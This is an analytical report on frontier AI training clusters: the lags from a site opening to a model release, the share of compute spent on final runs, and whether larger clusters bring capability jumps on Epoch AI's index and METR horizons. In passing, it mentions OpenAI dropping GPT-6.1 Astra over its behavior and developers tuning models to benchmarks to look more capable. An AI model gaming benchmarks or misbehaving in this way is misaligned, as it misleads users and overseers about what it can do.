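Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta began operating in October 2025 with GB200 racks, according to the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the site's first two buildings to 14 October 2025 and the next two to 14 June 2026, and describes the site as likely to provide training compute for OpenAI. A second Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, had about 450,000 H100-equivalents by mid-April 2026.

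No public source names the site where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra. The number of chips does not settle it either. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs. If they were GB200s, 100,000 of them would come to about 253,000 H100-equivalents, which would just fit into the first two buildings at Abilene and would fit easily into the first two at Atlanta. Astra began reaching customers on 3 September 2026, so each possible site gives a different lag:

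| If OpenAI trained Astra at | From | Lag to 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta, first two buildings | 14 October 2025 | 10.7 months |
| Abilene, first two buildings | 24 December 2025 | 8.3 months |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 16 April 2026 | 4.6 months |
| Abilene, first four buildings | 23 May 2026 | 3.4 months |

The last two would have been very fast for a new flagship, especially given OpenAI's summer pause, so the longer lags look more likely if Astra has a new base model. If OpenAI built it on an existing base and spent most of the compute on RL, even 3.4 months is possible.

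A model may have been trained at several sites at once. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater data centers with a dedicated fiber network so that they can work on one job, and Mark Russinovich has said that the infrastructure for training these models is now several data centers, not one or two. Microsoft also lists its own superintelligence team and its Copilot products among the network's users, so even a very large run there may not be OpenAI's. As developers join more sites together, models will less often be trained on a single cluster.

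### Google's sites and Gemini 4

Google's models are the hardest to link to particular sites, because Google has the most sites and discloses the least about them. By mid-June 2026, Epoch AI's series included more than a dozen Google sites with working AI chips. The largest, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000 H100-equivalents, far fewer than New Carlisle or Colossus 2.

However, Google can train on more than a single site. SemiAnalysis treated Google separately from its comparison of single clusters because the company has so much experience training across data centers. Epoch AI's figures add up to about 510,000 H100-equivalents at four sites around Omaha, on the Nebraska-Iowa border, and about 517,000 at three sites around Columbus, Ohio. Each group had roughly as much computing capacity as the four buildings then running at Abilene.

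No public source links Gemini 4 to either group or to any single site. Google opened these buildings in small steps over two years, so the lag might have no obvious start date even if Google named the sites. Google's total capacity is therefore a better basis for forecasting its models than any one construction project.

### From Blackwell's announcement to released models

Another way to measure the delay is to count from the announcement of a chip generation. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, more than two years before the release of the first flagship model that its maker has linked to a Blackwell site.

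| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Nvidia announces Blackwell |
| End of March 2025 | Suppliers begin shipping GB200 racks |
| June 2025 | Oracle begins delivering racks to Abilene |
| August 2025 | Patel and Nishball report that nobody has yet done a large training run on the racks |
| September and October 2025 | Tens of thousands or more GB200s are running at each of Abilene, Fairwater Atlanta, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 |
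| 6 April 2026 | The 110,000 GB300s at Colossus 2 are running |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 8 July 2026 | SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.5 |

GPT-5.5 came out 25 months after the announcement. Nvidia and its suppliers took 12 months to start shipping racks, and a whole building at Abilene was running 6 months later. OpenAI released the model 7 months after that, so the lag was little more than a quarter of the total.

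Developers probably used Blackwell chips for parts of earlier models without saying much about it, since several had GB200s for months before April 2026. The 25 months is therefore an upper limit on the lag to the first model of any kind. The time from large-scale shipping to a flagship was shorter for the GB300. Suppliers expected to ship large numbers of racks from September 2025, and Grok 4.5 came out about ten months later, compared with nearly 13 months between the first GB200 shipments and GPT-5.5. GB300 racks closely resemble GB200 racks, so engineers had already solved many of the problems.

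### The two periods side by side

| | 2020 to 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a usable lag | Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 |
| Range on the best starting dates | About 5 to 14 months | About 3 to 7 months |
| Range with other plausible starts | 3.4 to 14 months | 3 to 10 months |
| Best-documented case | Grok 3, 5.5 months | GPT-5.5, 6.9 months |

The newer lags look shorter, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and RL at Abilene may explain part of the difference. Comparing each company's newer model with its own earlier one is more informative. OpenAI's lag fell from at least 10 months for GPT-4 to about 7 for GPT-5.5. The time between the end of pretraining and release fell by more, from about seven months to under two, so it isn't clear that OpenAI got faster at turning new chips into a base model. SpaceXAI took 5.5 months with Grok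 3 and between 3.1 and 5.8 with Grok 4.5, which is consistent with no change.

The sites have grown much faster than the lag has shrunk. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. If a model is released seven months after its cluster opened, the world's largest site will typically have about twice the capacity of the largest site when the cluster opened. For example, when GPT-5.5 was released, Colossus 2 alone had more than twice the capacity that OpenAI could have used at Abilene, and SpaceXAI doubled Colossus 2's capacity again within two months.

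## Why do some new clusters not lead to a new flagship model?

Some new clusters never produce a new flagship, the most capable model a company offers. The training run may fail or produce a disappointing model. The company may use the chips to run experiments, train smaller models or serve users, or it may rent them to a competitor. In other cases the company does release a flagship but trained it across several sites, so a forecaster watching only one of them would not have predicted it.

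### Runs that fail or disappoint

Meta trained its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, but never released it. Behemoth had 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on more than 30 trillion tokens using 32,000 GPUs, according to Lockwood's *Llama 4*. Meta postponed the release from April 2025 to June, and then to the autumn or later. Its engineers were struggling to make meaningful improvements, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*, citing the Wall Street Journal.

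In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but was holding it back because it did poorly in internal tests. Testing stopped when Meta opened its Superintelligence Lab. By August the lab had abandoned Behemoth and started a new model from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again*.

A shortage of chips does not explain the failure. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining Behemoth took at least 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the GPUs were H100s running at 40% utilization, the run lasted about seven weeks, and Meta's cluster of more than 100,000 H100s could have done it in about two. Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about 17 months after Zuckerberg told investors that the cluster was in use.

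A training run can also fail because the chips or their software are not ready, as reportedly happened when the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips. Outsiders cannot tell from looking at a data center whether its chips can sustain a long run.

Some disappointing models reach customers, but not as the flagship the company intended. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. One of its analysts, Josh You, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A company can also drop a model because of how it behaves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

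### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, less than six months after GPT-4.5, and probably trained it with less compute. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reversal to a change in training methods.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which is all later training, including reinforcement learning (RL). New RL methods for teaching models to reason then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example of a developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training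 would cost another $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining spending about tenfold, to $20 million in this example, and get the same performance.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But RL on a large model takes more time and computing power, because the model has to generate many attempts at tasks, and the developer needs many experiments and well-designed tasks to make it work. Anthropic's models were better at coding than OpenAI's, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

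OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so the comparison is an inference. It also covers only the final training run. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's yearly spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5, some of that model's compute arguably counts too.

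Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, so a stage that started with a hundredth of pretraining's compute would match it after eight months. After that, scaling post-training further would take as much compute as scaling pretraining had. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI later described GPT-6 Astra's training run as its largest so far.

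During the reversal, growth in computing capacity did not reliably lead to larger training runs. OpenAI's total capacity more than quadrupled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), yet GPT-5, the flagship it released that summer, probably had a smaller final training run than the model before it.

### How much compute goes into final runs

The final run is the one that produces the model a company releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on such runs with all their spending on compute for R&D:

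| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went into experiments, generating synthetic training data, testing ideas at small scale, and training models that the companies never released.

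The OpenAI total comes from documents shown to investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, the latter spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If OpenAI had spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion, and final runs would be about 7% of it.

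Epoch AI calculated the cost of OpenAI's final training runs by adding up its estimates for the models released or announced up to March 2025, a cutoff that allows for the delay between training and release. GPT-4.5 accounts for about $390 million of the roughly $500 million total. That figure uses the geometric means of Epoch AI's estimated ranges, which were 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even with all three inputs at the top of their ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, or 24% of R&D spending. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but final runs clearly took a minority of R&D spending.

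The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, are based on better totals because both companies reported their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run from its FLOP, chip utilization and chip rental prices. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending. Without the Hailuo family, the final-run share of MiniMax's R&D compute spending falls to 12.2%, close to the shares for the other two developers.

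These are shares of spending, and experiments usually keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the share of FLOP that went into final runs was probably higher. The 10% also doesn't apply to each cluster, since a company is likely to put its final runs on its largest cluster and spread experiments over the others. Still, it would be normal for a new cluster to run only experiments for half a year, and those experiments may make the next flagship possible.

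A site may also be used mainly to run existing models for users. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between R&D and serving users, and a satellite image cannot show which of the two a building is for.

### Renting the cluster to a competitor

xAI built Colossus 1 and trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 there. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had bought xAI, leased the whole site to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts its capacity at 276,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that Anthropic started using it around 1 June. Anthropic announced that the chips would directly improve capacity for subscribers to its Claude Pro and Max plans, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. It raised usage limits the same day. A forecaster who saw only that a leading developer had gained 276,000 H100-equivalents might have expected a new Claude model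 from them, when their main purpose was to serve the existing ones.

According to CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal*, Elon Musk explained the lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic by saying that SpaceX had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Bloomberg's account, summarized in Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026), is less flattering. SpaceX had wanted to train Grok on three campuses at once, but there were delays in connecting Colossus 1 to two sites more than 10 miles away, and the network at Colossus 1 was aging. The site also mixes several generations of Nvidia chips, so in a synchronous run the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones.

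Both accounts can be true. xAI had trained two flagship models on Colossus 1 alone, so it was still a working training cluster, and the problem was connecting it to the larger clusters. It became less valuable for training because xAI built a better cluster nearby within about a year.

The lease also pays well. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for Colossus 1 and some capacity at Colossus 2, according to a passage of SpaceX's IPO filing quoted by Willison (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion to build and equip. The full rent would cover that in a little over ten months, but the true payback is slower because of running costs and because part of the rent is for Colossus 2. By November 2026, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute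 to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). A company in that position gives up a lot of income whenever it uses a large cluster for its own models.

Colossus 2 is now also shared. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection, the developer of Beam, has been paying $150 million a month since July 2026 for GB300s and other hardware there. SpaceX stated in its May filing that the delayed Grok 5 was in training at the site. Anyone estimating Grok 5's size from that of Colossus 2 would have to subtract the tenants' share, which SpaceX does not publish. The next notable model trained there could also come from a tenant.

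A lease can end much faster than a data center can be built. Either side can terminate the Anthropic agreement with 90 days' notice, so Colossus 1 could return to training Grok within three months without any change visible in satellite or aerial images.

### Training one model across several sites

A company can train a model at several sites by giving each a full copy of it. At each step, every site processes its share of a batch of training data and computes how the parameters should change. The sites then exchange and combine these proposed changes, called gradients, and every copy applies the same update. This works well if the exchange takes much less time than processing the batch.

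Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines an extreme example of decentralized training, a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites joined by 4,800 km of fiber. The model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, so it needs about 1.8 million updates. To finish the run in 100 days, each update can take no more than 4.8 seconds on average.

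At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients total about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. A connection carrying 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second would transfer them in 0.19 seconds, and the signal would take another 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the network. Each exchange would therefore take about 0.22 seconds, so the run would take less than 5% longer even if the chips sat idle during every exchange. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

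The drawbacks of training across several sites are mostly practical. More connections mean more places where a run can fail, and it is harder to save checkpoints and schedule work. The company also needs permits and skilled workers in many places. A future training method that requires much heavier communication might only work inside one site. For these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus as long as they can get enough power for it.

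On these figures, distance alone cannot explain the trouble at Colossus 1, because a signal crosses 10 miles of fiber in less than a tenth of a millisecond. The old network equipment and the mixture of chips are more likely causes, unless SpaceX was trying to split the model itself between sites, which requires far more frequent messages.

OpenAI pretrained GPT-4.5 across several data centers because no single cluster had enough compute, according to Tootoonchian, the OpenAI architect quoted in *GPT 4.5*. Google also split its Gemini 2.5 run across several buildings, according to Epoch AI, but this is a weaker example because the buildings were close together and a forecaster might well have counted them as one site. Nvidia has tested the method over a longer distance, training a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centers 1,000 km apart.

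A forecaster who watches single sites can miss a run like GPT-4.5's, since no one cluster needs to look big enough for it. This is a greater risk with OpenAI than with SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with about 15% of them in the two buildings then running at Abilene. SpaceXAI was using about 615,000, roughly 90% of them at its two Memphis sites. Construction in Memphis was therefore a fairly good guide to what SpaceXAI could train, at least until the company began renting out so much of the capacity.

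### The clusters missing from a list of lags

A cluster's lag can be measured only after someone releases a model trained on it. A list of lags therefore omits clusters with no released model, whether or not one is still coming, and so understates both the typical wait and the chance that a cluster will never lead to a release.

Suppose ten clusters open on the same day. Six lead to a flagship after 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 months, two more after 18 and 24 months, and two never do. After a year, a list of lags would contain six entries, with an average of 7.5 months and a maximum of 10. A forecaster who relied on this list would be almost certain that a new cluster will lead to a flagship within 10 months, when the real chance was 60%.

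The real list has the same problem. The six models with a usable lag, from GPT-4 to Grok 4.5, all came out within about 14 months of their clusters, measured from the best starting dates. Meta's 100,000-chip cluster is left out because no released model is known to have used much of it. If Muse Spark was the first to do so, the lag was about 17 months, and otherwise it was longer. Including this cluster changes the share released within 14 months from six out of six to six out of seven.

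Unreleased models are hard to count because companies rarely mention them. Behemoth is an exception, since Meta announced it before giving up on it. When reporters asked about its future, a Meta spokesperson replied, "we haven't released everything we've developed historically", according to Business Ghana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*.

Secrecy also hides successes, so counting every cluster without a publicly linked model as a failure would make clusters look much less productive than they are. New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta have no publicly linked model, but Anthropic and OpenAI may well have trained flagships there. A better method is to record each unmatched cluster as "no known model after so many months" and keep it in the calculation, as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a study ends. This corrects for clusters still waiting for a model,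 but not for links that companies have kept secret.

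## Have the first models from larger clusters brought a jump in capability?

Among the first models from record-size clusters, only GPT-4 was clearly above the trend of its time, by about 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5.5 was 1.5 points below the trend or 1.6 above it, depending on which version is counted. Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Llama 4, Grok 4 and Grok 4.5 were all below it. More compute seems to raise scores, but the gain from one doubling is only about the size of the normal scatter around the trend.

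### How Epoch AI builds the index

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because it can no longer distinguish the best models once they score near 100%. The ECI gets around this by linking 41 benchmarks of different difficulty, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners can compare students who sat different exams if enough other students sat both.

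For each model, Epoch AI estimates a capability C. For each benchmark it estimates a difficulty D and a slope α, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The three are linked by one formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. In Epoch AI's example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model with a capability of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. A model at 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

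Epoch AI fits all these numbers together, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. The calculation doesn't use training compute or release dates, so a link between compute and the index can't be an artifact of the method.

### What the index cannot show

An ECI point has no meaning of its own. Epoch AI argues that in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI has such equal steps, and compares the ECI to IQ. If the essay is right, GPT-4's 5-point gain in 2023 may not be the same amount of progress as a 5-point gain in 2026.

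Scores also change when Epoch AI adds new results and refits the index. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the data of 1 September 2026 and 162 in a *Data Insights* post two weeks later. Developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, which makes them look more capable than they are.

The index omits some qualities that matter to users. It doesn't measure cost, although IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the price. It also doesn't measure whether a model does what its user wanted. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, even though the model could solve extremely hard problems.

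### How far above the trend is a jump?

A model counts as a jump here if it scores above the trend for its release date. Beating the previous record is not enough, because the record rises every few months anyway.

Epoch AI fits two straight lines through the record-setting models. The first rises 6 points a year and covers models without extended reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The second rises 14 points a year and starts in September 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which were trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering.

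Epoch AI also publishes a 90% range for where the next record should fall. For 23 April 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the trend line was at 160.1 and the range was 157.2 to 164.8. To exceed that range, a model would have had to score almost 5 points above the line, equivalent to four months of normal progress. A smaller jump could be real, but one model's score wouldn't be enough to distinguish it from chance.

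### The scores

| Model | General release | Score | Best earlier score | Trend on that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | 118.6 (GPT-3.5) | 120.5 | +5.3 |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 139.1 | 142.7 (o1) | 143.4 | −4.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 137.6 | 142.7 (o1) | 143.8 | −6.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 April 2025 | 133.0 | 144.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 145.3 | −12.2 |
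| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 146.9 | 147.5 (o3-pro) | 148.9 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.7 | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 160.1 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 (site unknown) | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 153.9 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 163.1 | −9.2 |

The trend is Epoch AI's line for reasoning models in every row but the first. Differences come from unrounded scores.

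GPT-4 was 5.3 points above the trend in record scores when OpenAI released it, a lead of nearly eight months at the rate of progress before April 2024. The usual index starts in 2023, so it has no earlier models to compare GPT-4 with, but Epoch AI extended it back to December 2021 for a separate analysis. That analysis found that the record rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 a year after that. A line with those slopes through the 17 record-setting models was at about 120.5 when GPT-4 came out.

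The size of GPT-4's jump is uncertain. Its score in that version has a 90% interval from 114.6 to 132.7 because few of its benchmark results are informative. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI called a test run for the same system, was even further above the line, at 6.5 points. If both came from the Iowa cluster, the cluster's first two models were the two furthest above the trend in four years of data.

Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, both released in early 2025, came from some of the largest training runs of their time, but neither took the record score. They were the best models without reasoning, and reasoning models had already overtaken them. Grok 3 scored about 3.7 points above the older trend line for non-reasoning models, and GPT-4.5 about 2.1 points above it. The Grok 3 score is for the version that developers got in April, which Epoch AI lists without a reasoning setting.

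Llama 4 Maverick is a poor test of whether larger clusters bring a jump in capability, because it needed so little of Meta's new cluster. Grok 4 is a better test. It was a reasoning model with the largest training run in Epoch AI's list of compute estimates, but it scored just below what o3-pro had scored a month earlier.

The standard version of GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on 23 April 2026, 2.2 points more than the standard GPT-5.4 scored on 5 March (156.5). The trend of 14 points a year would give a gain of 1.9 points over those 49 days. The 0.3-point difference is tiny compared with GPT-5.5's interval, which runs from 156.4 to 161.5.

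The comparison is more favorable for the Pro versions. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 running several attempts in parallel when it answers, according to its system card (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, a gain of 3.2 points, compared with the 1.9 predicted by the trend.

Epoch AI's line includes GPT-5.5 Pro, which pulls the line toward that model's score. A line fitted to only the 11 earlier records predicts 159.4 for that day, so GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.3 points above the prediction, or about two months ahead. Earlier records typically missed that line by about 1 point, so the result is at the upper edge of the normal range. OpenAI's o1 was just as far above Epoch AI's line in December 2024, and nobody has linked it to a new record cluster.

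Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called GPT-5.5 "a real step forward", according to AI News, while the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the last two years of progress had felt "surprisingly slow".

Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI's first model with a probable link to the GB300s at Colossus 2, was 9 points below the trend. It scored 1.8 points more than Grok 4.20 had in February. Average progress at the frontier over those 141 days would have added 5.5 points. Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, added another 2.3 points in five weeks, so extra training on the existing base raised the company's score faster than the new base had.

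**The Mythos class.** Claude Fable 5 beat the previous record by less than a point, but it scored 4.8 points higher than Anthropic's previous best, Claude Opus 4.8, which came out only 12 days earlier. Anthropic had already given some customers Mythos Preview in April. If the preview was as capable as Fable 5, it was about 3 points above the trend when those customers got it. Fable 5's training site is unknown, so even a clear jump would not be evidence about a particular cluster.

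On some benchmarks the gap was much wider. Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, against about 75% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. This jump in mathematics is obscured in the combined index, which averages results across benchmarks.

GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI's largest training run so far, scored 166 on the index in mid-September, when the trend line was at about 165.5. However, the version of the index that produced this score also rated GPT-5.6 Sol about a point higher than the version used to fit the trend line did. That difference is larger than Astra's half-point lead, so Astra was on trend.

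### METR's time horizons

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures capability as a length of time. It gives models tasks that take skilled people anywhere from seconds to many hours, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Epoch AI has published METR's results up to November 2025, which include only three of the models above or their close relatives:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
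|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.15 minutes |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 6.6 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes |

The horizon doubled every 6.5 months on average from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and every 6.2 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so GPT-4 falls almost exactly on a steady trend between GPT-3 and GPT-5. But progress between these models was uneven. GPT-4 Turbo came 13 months after GPT-4, and its horizon was only about a fifth longer. This is consistent with capability stepping up when a new cluster produces a model and then staying flat for a long time.

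Grok 4 set a record on METR's time-horizon measure, though not on the ECI. Its time horizon was 21% longer than that of o3, which was released 12 weeks earlier. A doubling every 6.2 months would have produced a 36% increase over that period. The confidence interval for Grok 4 runs from 48 to 232 minutes, so the difference between 21% and 36% means little.

The test can't be extended to the newest clusters because models from GPT-5.5 onward are near or beyond the point where METR runs out of long enough tasks. METR's time-horizon measurements reached roughly 17 hours in April 2026, according to Globaia, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

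### The case that bigger clusters bring better models

Scaling laws are the theoretical reason to expect larger clusters to produce more capable models. Researchers found that a model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls predictably as developers add compute and data in the right proportion. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) summarizes this work and notes that loss correlates reasonably well with performance on many useful tasks. That is why companies were willing to spend billions on larger runs before knowing how the models would turn out. The laws are less reliable for particular abilities, which have sometimes appeared without anyone predicting them from the loss.

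GPT-4's history fits this. It led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude 3 Opus then overtook it by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Rivals took a long time to assemble similar clusters, and the frontier hardly moved until they had.

The two disappointing models of early 2025 also look better next to their direct predecessors. GPT-4.5 scored 8.3 points more than the GPT-4o version from three months earlier, and Grok 3 beat the Grok 2 version from two months earlier by the same margin, with ten times the compute according to xAI. Each gain equals about seven months of progress along the steeper line. With Colossus 1, xAI narrowed its gap to o1 from 12 points to less than 4.

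People who think pretraining still brings gains cite Gemini 3 Pro and the Mythos class as recent examples. Gemini 3 Pro beat the record set six weeks earlier by 2.8 points, when the trend predicted a gain of 1.6. It was still 1 point below the trend line because the previous record had been further below it. Neither Google nor Anthropic has published the training compute of these models, so outsiders can't tell how much of their gains came from larger pretraining runs.

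### The case against

As far as outsiders can tell, most records have come without a new cluster. Thirteen reasoning models set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, and GPT-5.5 Pro is the only one whose developer has named a record-size training site. Secrecy explains some of that, but it can't explain OpenAI's progress between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, when its best score rose by 11.5 points, or 13 a year. If GPT-5.5's base model was OpenAI's first new one since GPT-4.5, that progress came from better RL, better algorithms and more computing power used when the model answers.

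Epoch AI dates the acceleration of the index to 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, it found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. RL training has not focused on that kind of task. If larger pretraining runs had caused the acceleration, it should presumably have appeared on WeirdML too. This is a rough check, and Epoch AI has only about a year of earlier data for the benchmark.

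AI may also be speeding up AI research. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but warned that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. Faster research would raise scores even without a new cluster.

Rivals with far less compute have caught up quickly. Epoch AI's inputs for estimating the cost of GPT-4.5 imply that its training took about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization, more than 12 times the estimate for GPT-4. Less than a month after GPT-4.5 came out, DeepSeek released a new version of its V3 model that scored 137.1, half a point below GPT-4.5. Training the DeepSeek model took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 80 times less than GPT-4.5.

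Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. That is shorter than most of the lags between a cluster coming online and the release of its first model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between leading developers has also been narrowing. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a coding test, while the Google model led on a test of business workflows, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

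### Was GPT-4.5 a fair test?

Defenders of scaling reply that GPT-4.5 did not get the RL that OpenAI later gave to large models, so its score understates the benefit of its size. DeepSeek's models allow a rough estimate of how much RL would have added. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, adding about 18% to the compute, and the score rose from 133.1 to 139.7. The same 6.6-point gain would have raised GPT-4.5 to 144.2, which would have been a record in February 2025 but only 0.4 points above the trend.

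So with RL, GPT-4.5 would have been a respectable flagship but still not a jump in capability. By the same estimate, Grok 3 would have reached 145.7, about 2 points above the trend. RL might add more to a larger model than it did to V3, which would support the defenders' argument, but nobody has published a direct comparison.

A second reply applies to all the progress between clusters. Better algorithms come from experiments, and both experiments and RL need chips, so larger clusters may have contributed to the steady rise without producing a visible jump at any one release. This is plausible, but it weakens the forecaster's claim, because a gain spread over many models can't be predicted from the date a cluster comes online.

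DeepSeek's result may also overstate its model's ability, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize harder for benchmarks. If DeepSeek did, GPT-4.5 was ahead by more than half a point in practice.

### How much does compute explain?

Epoch AI's page on the acceleration lists training-compute estimates for 15 of the models that METR has tested. Thirteen of them came out with or after GPT-4 and also have an ECI score. Straight-line fits to those 13, with compute on a logarithmic scale, give the share of the differences between models that each factor accounts for:

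| Factor | Share of variation in ECI | Share of variation in METR horizon (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone | 14% | 25% |
| Release date alone | 71% | 58% |
| Both together | 83% | 80% |

A model's release date predicts its capability far better than the compute used to train it. Among models released at the same time, ten times the compute goes with about 4 more ECI points, while each later year of release goes with about 10. A tenfold larger run therefore went with about the same gain as a release five months later.

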